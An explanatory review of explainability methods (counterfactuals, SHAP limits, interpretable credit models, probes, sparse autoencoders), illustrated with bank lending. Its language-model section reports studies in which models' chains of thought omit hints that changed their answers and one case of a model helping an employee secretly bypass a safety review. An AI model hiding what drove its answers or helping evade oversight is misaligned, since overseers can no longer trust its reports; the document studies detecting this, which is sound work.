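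Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of this kind. By the rule of three, detecting a feature that changes the decision in 1 pair in 1,000 would take about 3,000 pairs. The auditor could instead learn the whole linear classifier, which takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerated error. If the explanation gives the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, one query is enough. The auditor submits any case and checks whether the feature differs in the counterfactual. If it does, the feature's weight is not zero.

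This result depends on the distance measure and on the honesty of whoever runs the model. If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest case in the loan example is (4, 2), which would wrongly suggest that savings have no weight. An auditor can easily check that a counterfactual flips the decision by submitting it as a new query. Checking that no nearer case flips it can be computationally hard for some kinds of model.

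Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €20,000 and more than one missed payment", that almost always leads to the same decision when it holds. Yadav and colleagues show that in the worst case, an auditor of a linear classifier needs essentially as many queries with anchors as without them. In their test on decision trees, the model's owner disclosed the path of yes-or-no questions behind each decision. On data about credit card defaults, an auditor needed 54 queries on average to discover that a tree with 1,030 nodes used the customer's sex, compared with 905 with random testing.

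### Advice that fails under another model

Even with one fixed model, a bank can choose among many true counterfactuals. It could tell the applicant in the loan example to earn more, save more or do some of both. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different options, since the smallest change may not be the easiest for a particular person.

The choice becomes riskier when the bank could just as well have used a different model. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank replaces its model with an equally accurate one that approves applicants when 1.8 × income + 1.3 × savings is at least 10. The applicant at (3, 2) still scores 8. If she followed the original advice and reached (3.8, 2.4), she would score 9.96, and the bank would refuse her again. Raising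 only her income to 4 would also fail, with a score of 9.8, but raising only her savings to 4 would succeed.

The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it only just reaches the threshold. If retraining is as likely to lower a person's new score as to raise it, the advice will fail half the time. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025) cites several studies in which counterfactuals from one model often failed on other, equally good models.

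A bank can look for advice that works under several models. The case (3.75, 2.5) scores exactly 10 under both of the models above, and its distance from the applicant is 0.90, hardly more than the original 0.89. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, extend this idea to a whole set of linear models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. They approximate the set with an ellipsoid and require

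θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

where θ holds the best model's weights, t is the approval threshold, ε is how much worse the other models may fit, and H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is a safety margin, and it is larger where the data leave the weights uncertain. Advice that satisfies the condition works for every model in the ellipsoid. For neural networks, the method allows only the last layer of weights to vary.

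*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) instead takes a finite list of models, which may be of quite different types, and a limit on how much the applicant can change. An algorithm then searches within that limit for the change that most raises the lowest score from any of the models. In experiments on six datasets, a higher limit generally made the advice work under more models, but requiring more diverse models to accept it could substantially reduce its success. Sometimes no suitable advice exists, because no case is approved by all the models or because the applicant cannot reach one that is. Neither method protects an applicant if the bank later tightens its cutoff or retrains on data from a recession and gets a model outside the set.

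### Contesting a decision

An applicant who is refused a loan can accept the decision and follow the bank's advice on changing her circumstances, or she can contest the refusal as wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations do not give her sufficient grounds to contest it, even by the bank's own standards. By those standards, a refusal is wrong if she would repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the bank can also count a refusal as wrong if her true probability of repaying, given accurate information about her features, is above its threshold.

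A counterfactual may conflict with a reasonable expectation, such as that two almost identical applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this expectation is correct, the model makes a wrong decision somewhere close to the applicant. But the mistake may be that the model approved the other person. In their counterexample, each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repayment, and the bank wants to approve applicants above 0.5. The bank's faulty model approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 could complain that the model approves somebody at 0.26, but the bank should refuse both. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions for LIME and anchors.

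Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is an incorrect record. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose file lists two missed payments that belong to somebody else. If the model approves the applicant once the bank corrects the file, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Another kind is relevant information that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. They prove that extra information does not cause an ideal predictor to make more mistakes on average. Banks have no ideal predictor for whatever an applicant might submit, so in practice the bank and the applicant would have to negotiate.

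The third is disagreement among equally well-supported models. If 40 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 60 would refuse her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. A bank that picked one at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of picking one that was wrong about her. This is a good reason to review her case, but it does not mean her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, all 60 models that refuse her are right.

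Huang and Grote do not address this argument, but under their lower standard, evidence only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can meet this standard. If a hiring model rejects someone but would have accepted the same application from a white candidate, that person has strong grounds for a review, even if one more year of experience would also have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues do not dispute this, because they leave discrimination out of their analysis.

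The counterfactuals most useful for contesting a decision usually involve changes to race, sex or age, which are useless as advice because people cannot easily make them. A single explanation therefore rarely serves both purposes, and an organisation could choose one that conceals discrimination. Checking one attribute at a time may also miss discrimination. For example, a model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. With five yes-or-no attributes, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

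Huang and Grote also doubt that counterfactuals will help people find incorrect records. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual will reveal the mistake only if it happens to include that ratio. Showing the applicant her file would be easier. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access of this kind. The limit matters because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. If the model is linear and the bank supplies the exact nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, one answer is enough to calculate the ratios of all the model's weights.

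## What an explanation of one decision reveals about the model

An explanation covers one decision, but people usually want to use it to learn about others. An applicant who reads that her income counted against her wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. An auditor who sees a contribution of zero for postcode wants to know whether the model ignores postcodes. Two mathematical studies have found that a single explanation may not support such inferences at all unless its recipient also knows how complicated the model can be.

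### Attributions and the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, such as the average over the background data. It is linear if it explains a sum of functions by explaining each one separately and adding the results. When a score is the sum of one function per feature, each feature's contribution then depends only on that feature's function.

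If a model has one feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose applicants' values for this feature are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the score equals the feature. The average score is 0.5, so an applicant at 0.5 gets an attribution of 0, although raising the feature would raise the score. Now suppose the score is 1 minus the feature. An applicant at 0.2 scores 0.8 and gets an attribution of +0.3, although raising the feature would lower the score.

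No way of reading the attribution can fix this, because two models can agree on both the output and the attribution and still behave in opposite ways. A third model's score is the feature plus 0.6 for values up to 0.4, and 0.3 for all higher values. Its average score is also 0.5, and it gives the applicant at 0.2 the same score of 0.8 and the same attribution of +0.3. But under this model, raising that applicant's feature a little raises the score.

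Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a small rise in income would raise the score, and answers it by applying some rule to the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it answers yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the chance that it answers no when no is correct. Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a better total than this:

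sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here each term is the lowest value across all the models that might be in use. The reason is the same as in the example. If the same attribution can come from both a "yes" model and a "no" model, a rule that answers yes with probability q when given that attribution has a sensitivity of at most q and a specificity of at most 1 − q.

The theorem assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour near the applicant, and that the class of possible models is rich enough that this behaviour does not determine what the model does further away, where some of the background cases lie. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. Straight lines do not, so if the bank knows that the score is a straight line in income and the applicant earns more than average, a positive contribution does mean that more income raises the score. The theorem applies to questions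 about small changes to a case, whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

The theorem does not cover gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients directly measure the effect of a very small change, so they suit a user who wants to know that effect.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues, in a paper they revised in November 2026, ask for much less than a correct answer to a particular question. They ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's outputs for other cases. Suppose the recipient knows that the model f belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees. Once she has seen the output for her own case x₀, the models that remain possible are

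F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

After she receives the explanation, she can rule out every model that would not have produced it. Günther and colleagues call the set of remaining models F_explain. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other cases, there is some chance that the models in F_explain cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the models in F_predict can.

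By this standard, an explanation can be faithful and still uninformative. If the bank "explained" a risk estimate of 11% by repeating that the model's output was 11%, the statement would match the model perfectly and rule nothing out. For the common kinds of explanation, the answer depends on what the recipient knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
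|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | A function whose slope and curvature are both limited |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
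| Nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proofs of the negative results change a model in places that a random sample is almost certain to miss. For gradients, they change the model within a region around the applicant too small to contain any of the sampled cases. The model can then have any gradient at her position, whatever its outputs for the people in the sample.

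SHAP values depend on more of the model, but they can still leave its outputs for other cases undetermined. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. When features vary continuously, a random sample almost surely contains no such case. A deep enough tree can then put each sampled case in a tiny region of its own, give it any output, and adjust the outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, all without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

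Nearest counterfactuals and exceptionless anchors describe the model's decisions across a whole region. If the nearest approved case is at a distance of 0.89 from the applicant, the model refuses everyone closer to her than that. An ordinary counterfactual gives the decision at only one other point, so it does not show what happens to an applicant who ends up near that point but not exactly on it.

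Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, except for overlapping anchors, which can combine into a single anchor without exceptions. This is a problem for analysts who average many SHAP explanations to get a picture of the whole model. However, the proof covers only what analysts can rule out with certainty, not what many explanations might make probable.

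The results also assume an honest explainer and an exact calculation, so better software cannot change them. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a way to compute exact SHAP values for neural networks, with guaranteed bounds. This removes sampling error from an attribution but cannot add information that the exact values lack.

The SHAP theorem is hard to apply to real lending for two reasons. First, it assumes that all features vary continuously, but loan applications include counts such as missed payments, and many applicants share the same count. Second, SHAP is formally informative for every real tree, because all of them have limited depth, but the proof for trees of depth K relies on about 2ᴷ other cases, which is 16 for a depth of 4 and more than 10¹⁵ for a depth of 50. A credit model that adds up hundreds of small trees can be equivalent to a single tree far deeper than 50. Günther and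 colleagues define whether an explanation carries information but leave how much it carries to future work.

### Limits on how fast the score can change

An explanation becomes much more useful when it comes with a guarantee about the model's robustness. Suppose that a bank approves applicants with a score above 0, and that the score never changes by more than L for each unit of distance between two cases. If an applicant has a score of s, the decision cannot flip within a distance of

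|s| / L

With a score of 0.6 and a maximum slope of 0.2, the distance is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Everyone within a distance of 3 gets the same decision, and the bank does not need to run the model on any of them.

The same calculation applies to a counterfactual. In the loan example, where the model approves applicants when 2 × income + savings is at least 10, the steepest slope is √5, or about 2.24. An applicant with an income of 4.5 and savings of 2.5 scores 11.5, which is 1.5 above the threshold, so the model also approves everybody within 1.5 / 2.24 = 0.67 of that case. The nearest counterfactual, at (3.8, 2.4), scores exactly 10 and has no margin. A bank that wants its advice to leave some room for error should therefore choose a counterfactual further from the threshold and report its score and the slope limit.

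A limited slope is not enough to make gradients informative, because a model can rise gently at one point and fall gently just beyond it. The gradient itself must also change slowly. If the score rises by 0.2 per unit at the applicant's position and this rate cannot change by more than 0.1 per unit, then an increase of t changes the score by at least

0.2t − 0.05t²

This is positive for every t below 4, so any increase smaller than 4 raises her score. The guarantee does not have to cover the whole model. Günther and colleagues show that, for models with a limited slope, a gradient is informative if the bank also reports a radius around the applicant within which the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate.

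Some neural networks are designed to have a limited slope, and verification methods can compute a limit for others. Models built from decision trees have no such limit, because their scores jump wherever a tree splits. For these models the bank would have to report something else, such as the size of the region around the applicant in which no split changes the decision.

### Putting the question to the model

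An analyst with access to the model can investigate a specific question about its behaviour by running it on cases chosen for that purpose, rather than inferring the answer from an attribution. To find out whether the model uses postcodes, for example, the analyst can change the postcodes on many applications and see whether the scores change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated querying of this kind can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

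The number of queries needed depends on how many features may change at once. Trying five values of one feature takes five queries, and doing the same for each of ten features in turn takes 50. But trying every combination of those values takes 5¹⁰ queries, or almost 10 million. Calculating SHAP values directly for ten features requires evaluating 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of features. With 100 background cases for each set, that takes about 100,000 queries for a single applicant.

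With a slope limit, the bank can use a few queries to prove that a decision holds across a range of inputs. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.2 for each €1,000 of income, and the bank runs the model at every €1,000 from €32,000 to €42,000, with the applicant's other features unchanged. Every income in that range is within €500 of one of the eleven tested, so its score is within 0.1 of a score the bank has seen. If all eleven scores are above 0.1, the model approves her at every income in the range. The same grid over ten features would need 11¹⁰ queries, or about 26 billion, so this kind of proof is practical only for a few features at a time.

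*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies minimal sets of features that guarantee a decision. For some models, finding such a set for one case is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large model. A minimal set that works across all cases can be easier to find.

Deciding what to ask about a decision is often harder than querying the model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports that, in a lending model built from many decision trees, the leading reason for a decision can change with the comparison. One comparison concerns whether the applicant passes. Another concerns how much her use of revolving credit, such as credit cards, changes the odds of default once the lender knows the rest of her record. Until the lender chooses between them, it cannot identify the main reason, even with unlimited queries.

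Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose starting from the decision that an explanation is meant to improve. They would measure the most any user could gain from the explanation, how much of that gain the human decision-maker does not already achieve without it, and how much people's decisions improve when they see it. At the bank, the decision might be whether a loan officer should send a refusal for review. If the explanation does not improve the officer's choices, it has no value for that purpose, whatever its mathematical properties.

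Querying the model also requires access, which an applicant rarely has. If the bank gives her only an attribution, she cannot check how a change to her application would affect the decision, though the bank could do so in a fraction of a second.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Defenders of attributions can reply that these theorems concern what is possible and that most models are better behaved than the ones in the proofs. Developers do not normally build a credit model that reverses direction in a tiny region around one applicant. This is a reasonable objection to the results about unlimited classes. It is weaker against the one-feature example, because both models there are straight lines. An applicant at 0.5 gets an attribution of 0 whether the score equals the feature or 1 minus the feature.

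However, a model's simplicity helps only those who know about it. If the bank has checked that its scores change slowly, it can tell the applicant, who can then draw conclusions about similar cases. Without that check, she is guessing. The decision boundaries in Günther and colleagues' illustration show how such a guess can be wrong. A shallow tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, are both consistent with the same counterfactual. The shallow tree gives the same decision throughout the surrounding area, but the forest's decision changes after only a slight change to the case.

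The theorems matter less when an explanation is only a lead to check. Günther and colleagues say that local explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code. A developer can check a surprising attribution directly, as with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". A false lead wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, which is much less harmful than an applicant taking a different job because of a misleading explanation.

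Even in research, attributions have a mixed record of leading to discoveries. *EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency*, a sceptical review, names only one case known to its author in which people learned something truly new about a model from attributions. Researchers used attributions for the words in a text to help people find small changes that would fool a language classifier. The method worked, but it required a lot of human effort and could search only near an existing example.

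### Models that people can read

Another response is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for organisations to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use inherently interpretable ones instead. Such a model is simple enough for people to follow how it computes an output. Examples include short decision trees, logistic regression and explainable boosting machines.

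An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each feature. As *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes it, the model has the form

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where E[Y] is the predicted average outcome, here the probability of default, and g is a fixed transformation, usually the logarithm of the odds. The training software takes the features in turn. It fits a small tree on one feature to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next, repeating the cycle many times. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which people can view as coloured grids.

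Suppose the bank's model has a starting value of −3.0, and the refused applicant gets +0.9 for her two missed payments, +0.3 for her debts and −0.3 for her income. The total is −2.1, which corresponds to a risk of 11%. The curve for missed payments shows that an applicant with none gets −0.2. With no missed payments and everything else the same, her total would be −3.2 and her risk about 4%, well below the 8% cutoff. Anyone with the curves can work this out without running the model.

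The curves can also show whether a claim holds for every possible applicant. If the income curve never rises and income appears in no paired term, the model never rates anyone as riskier when only their income increases. But applicants can check this only if the bank publishes the whole curve. SHAP gives an applicant only her own point on each curve, measured from the average, and Günther and colleagues prove that this is uninformative if the curves can have unlimited detail.

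The main objection to simpler models is that they may predict less accurately. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that logistic regression remains the default in regulated retail lending. It also cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers, in which methods that combine many models scored 3 to 5 points of AUC higher than logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so a gain of 4 points means ranking another 4 in 100 such pairs correctly. That could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. One compromise is to add useful patterns from decision trees to a logistic regression as extra terms.

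Explainable boosting machines seem to close much of this gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests in which they performed about as well as XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares them with nine alternatives for predicting heart disease from survey answers. In one version of the task, the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a specialised processor.

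Results on one health survey may not carry over to loans, and results across more datasets are more mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was less predictable for sorting cases into classes, which is closer to what a lender does. Models designed to use as few rules as possible took much longer to train. An opaque model, a pretrained neural network, ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, according to its developers' report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Rankings across many datasets do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose on its own loans by using an interpretable model, so the bank would have to train both kinds and compare them. If the difference is negligible, the bank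 has little reason to choose the opaque model.

People can misinterpret a model even when they can read it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose failures in a payment network cause some late payments, and the bank records how many of these failures affected each customer. The failures are unrelated to default, but a good model will subtract them from the count of late payments. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals can all give weight to such a feature, and the coefficients of a linear model do too. Someone reading those coefficients can correctly conclude that the model lowers its risk estimate for customers with more network failures, but not that those customers default less often.

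## Stated reasons and internal measurements in language models

The methods described so far suit a model with a fixed list of features and a single number as its output. A language model instead takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

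Suppose the bank also uses a language model to read each applicant's loan file and write a one-page summary for the loan officer. The officer makes the decision but may read little besides the summary. If the summary describes the applicant with two missed payments as "high-risk", the officer needs to know where that judgement came from.

### Text as input and output

To use SHAP on the assistant, an analyst could treat each token in the file as a feature. A file of 3,000 tokens has 2³⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Each token in a 300-token summary also needs its own attribution, which makes 900,000 contributions in total. It is also unclear what leaving out a token means. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning. Deleting "payment" leaves a sentence nobody would write, and the model's output for it may be arbitrary. SHAP has the same problem with correlated features in a loan application,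 but in a text it affects almost every token.

Counterfactual explanations are not much better. The smallest change to the original text that alters the summary might be just a typing error, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts.

The output is also harder to define. The officer wants to know why the summary called the applicant high-risk, not why the token "high" had a probability of 0.62. Two summaries can mean the same thing while sharing few words. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same file can produce different summaries on different runs.

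Some of the older methods still work in a coarser form. If the file contains eight documents and the analyst treats each as one feature, there are only 256 combinations, so she can rerun the assistant with different documents left out. This may show that a letter from the applicant's employer mattered, but not which statement in it did. For more detail, organisations can examine the model's stated reasons and, if they have white-box access, measure its internal state.

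### The hint experiment

Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

In the standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. When the software always picks the most probable token, the two runs should differ only because of the hint.

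In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts shifted models' answers even though the models' written reasoning never mentioned the bias. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained one. In those cases, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged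 least often, at 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought. A chain of thought can contain a reference to a professor's opinion without an admission that it determined the answer, so a keyword search will tend to give a higher rate than a judge who looks for that admission.

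How much readers learn about a model's reasons also depends on which text they see. Many models write their chain of thought in a separate channel before writing an answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) classified 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. More than half of the answers did not mention the hint, and in 11.8% of cases neither the answer nor the chain of thought did. One model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer in 94.7% of cases; another did so in 19.6%. If the bank's supplier provides only the answer, loan officers will miss most of what the chain of thought would have told them.

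### Omitted reasons and invented ones

If a hint changes a model's answer and the model's text does not mention the hint, that single case proves that the model's stated reasons can leave out a real influence. The rates at which models acknowledge hints are harder to apply to the bank, because they come from hints planted in exam questions and vary so much between models that the bank would have to measure its own model. The rates may not hold even for similar kinds of hint. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

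A chain of thought that omits a hint can still be informative. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways a hint could act. It might produce one glaringly illogical step, or it might slightly bias many steps, so that the written reasoning does lead to the answer but under the hint's influence. To tell these apart, researchers rerun the model from different points in the chain of thought and see where the likely answer starts to shift.

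Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a supervisor. If the assistant writes that it will ignore a document because it is too long, the bank has good reason to investigate. But the bank cannot conclude that the assistant used every document just because its reasoning doesn't mention ignoring any.

The hint experiment detects reasons that a model leaves out, but it cannot detect a stated reason that had no effect on the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test for such reasons. The researcher changes the factors in the prompt that were presented as decisive in the chain of thought, then checks whether the model's answer changes as its reasoning implies.

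*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers inserted text into a model's chain of thought. The text told the model to leave an expected item out of its answer, for example to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The researchers then checked whether the answer changed and asked the model why. Models tended not to disclose the influence of the inserted text, even though it was in their own reasoning.

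### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. Its software collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, suggests causes, edits the prompt to remove each one, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

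In one case, a model misread a short piece of computer code, stating that a function returned values from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses with those names and in 1 of 30 after the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b". In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the investigation traced this to a line in the model's instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". Investigations cost about $1 to $2 each. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured changes as established, because the accompanying written explanations are often partly wrong.

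The bank can do the same with its assistant. Suppose the summary says that the applicant is high-risk because of her two missed payments. Her file also contains a note in which a branch employee calls her "disorganised". The bank makes one edit at a time, runs the assistant 30 times on each version and counts the summaries that call her high-risk. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Summaries that call her high-risk |
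|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 |
| Without the missed payments | 21 of 30 |
| Without the employee's note | 9 of 30 |

With samples of this size, each difference has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Removing the note lowers the rate by 50 points, far more than chance would explain, yet the summary never mentioned the note. Removing the missed payments lowers the rate by 10 points, which could be chance. The stated reason is therefore at best incomplete. The missed payments might still matter if the note alone is enough to produce the label, so the bank should also try removing both. It should test some neutral edits too, because even a change of wording can alter a language model's output.

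Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can explain its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. Earlier studies that used planted hints reached different conclusions on this point. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

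Developers can also try to train models to write more faithful reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered arithmetic questions with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could score about 75% by following them, without doing any arithmetic. Several changes to training made the chains of thought more faithful in this setting. But such gains may not carry over to ordinary tasks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on a more general set.

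### Probes

A neural network turns its input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. In a language model, each token position has a list of thousands of activations at every layer. An analyst with white-box access can record this list, h, and look for information in it.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In the simplest kind, the analyst chooses weights w and a constant b so that

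p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for texts with some property and close to 0 for texts without it. For example, the bank could record activations from 2,000 loan files, half of which contain a missed payment, and train a probe to tell the two halves apart. It would then test the probe on files that it had not used in training, preferably from other branches, in case the probe had merely picked up one branch's standard wording.

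Suppose the assistant leaves the missed payments out of a summary, but the probe detects them in the activations. This suggests that the model had encoded the information and that the fault arose when it composed the summary. An engineer would then check the instructions for writing summaries rather than the software that reads scanned documents.

However, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a tiny network might have two activations, h₁ and h₂, and an output of 3h₁. If h₂ is 1 for every file with a missed payment and 0 for every other file, a probe can read the missed payments from h₂ with perfect accuracy, even though h₂ has no effect on the output. Likewise, a successful probe for a protected attribute would not show that the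 assistant discriminates. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what an analyst has already decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to break activations down into components without being told which ones to find. It approximates each list of activations as

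h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

where each d is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that direction in the current text. Researchers call the directions features, although they are not features in the sense of inputs such as income. The training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total of the strengths, so only a few of the many thousands of directions are active at once. An analyst, or another language model, then reads the texts in which a direction is most active and gives it a label such as "overdue debts".

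Researchers check how closely the sum reproduces the activations and whether the label predicts where the direction will be active in new texts. Neither check shows that the direction helps produce the output. Madsen and colleagues note that a direction can help reconstruct an activation without corresponding to any causal unit in the model's computation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for reading a model's activations help predict what the model will do. The tools were sparse autoencoders, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and a tool that answers questions about them. A language model acted as the analyst. It read a conversation and estimated the probability that a certain edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. One version of the analyst had only the conversation, while three others could each also query one of the tools up to five times.

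None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and for analysts from three developers. The tools usually detected both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped analysts find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, which an analyst can spot because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Ordinary behaviour leaves no such trace because its causes are ordinary, such as a misleading name in the prompt. Their experiment covered only tools that read activations, so its results are not evidence against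 methods that change them.

### Interventions on activations

To find out whether an internal feature causes an output, a researcher has to change it and see what happens. One way is to add a multiple of a direction d to the activations during a run:

h′ = h + αd

Another method is to copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another. In the tiny network above, the output is 3h₁, so changing h₂ from 1 to 0 leaves it unchanged, while lowering h₁ from 0.5 to 0 reduces it from 1.5 to 0. The intervention therefore distinguishes h₁, which affects the output, from h₂, which a probe can read but which has no effect on the output.

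If the assistant stopped calling applicants high-risk when the bank weakened the "overdue debts" direction, the bank would have evidence that the direction influences the label. It would need to compare this effect with that of equally large changes along random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's output. A large α also pushes activations to values that no real text produces, much as SHAP can combine one person's small loan with another's large repayment. If the label stays the same, the model may still use the information, because another part of the network may carry a copy of it.

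A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot use probes, sparse autoencoders or interventions, because they all need white-box access. Editing the file and rerunning the assistant needs only black-box access and answers the officer's question more directly.

### Language models trained to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, take an approach similar to the explainable boosting machine: they build a model whose output is a sum of terms that people can read. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. Just before it chooses a token, it expresses its internal state as a combination of labelled concepts plus a remainder. The score for each possible token y is then

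score(y) = Σ cₖ(eₖ·W_y) + u·W_y

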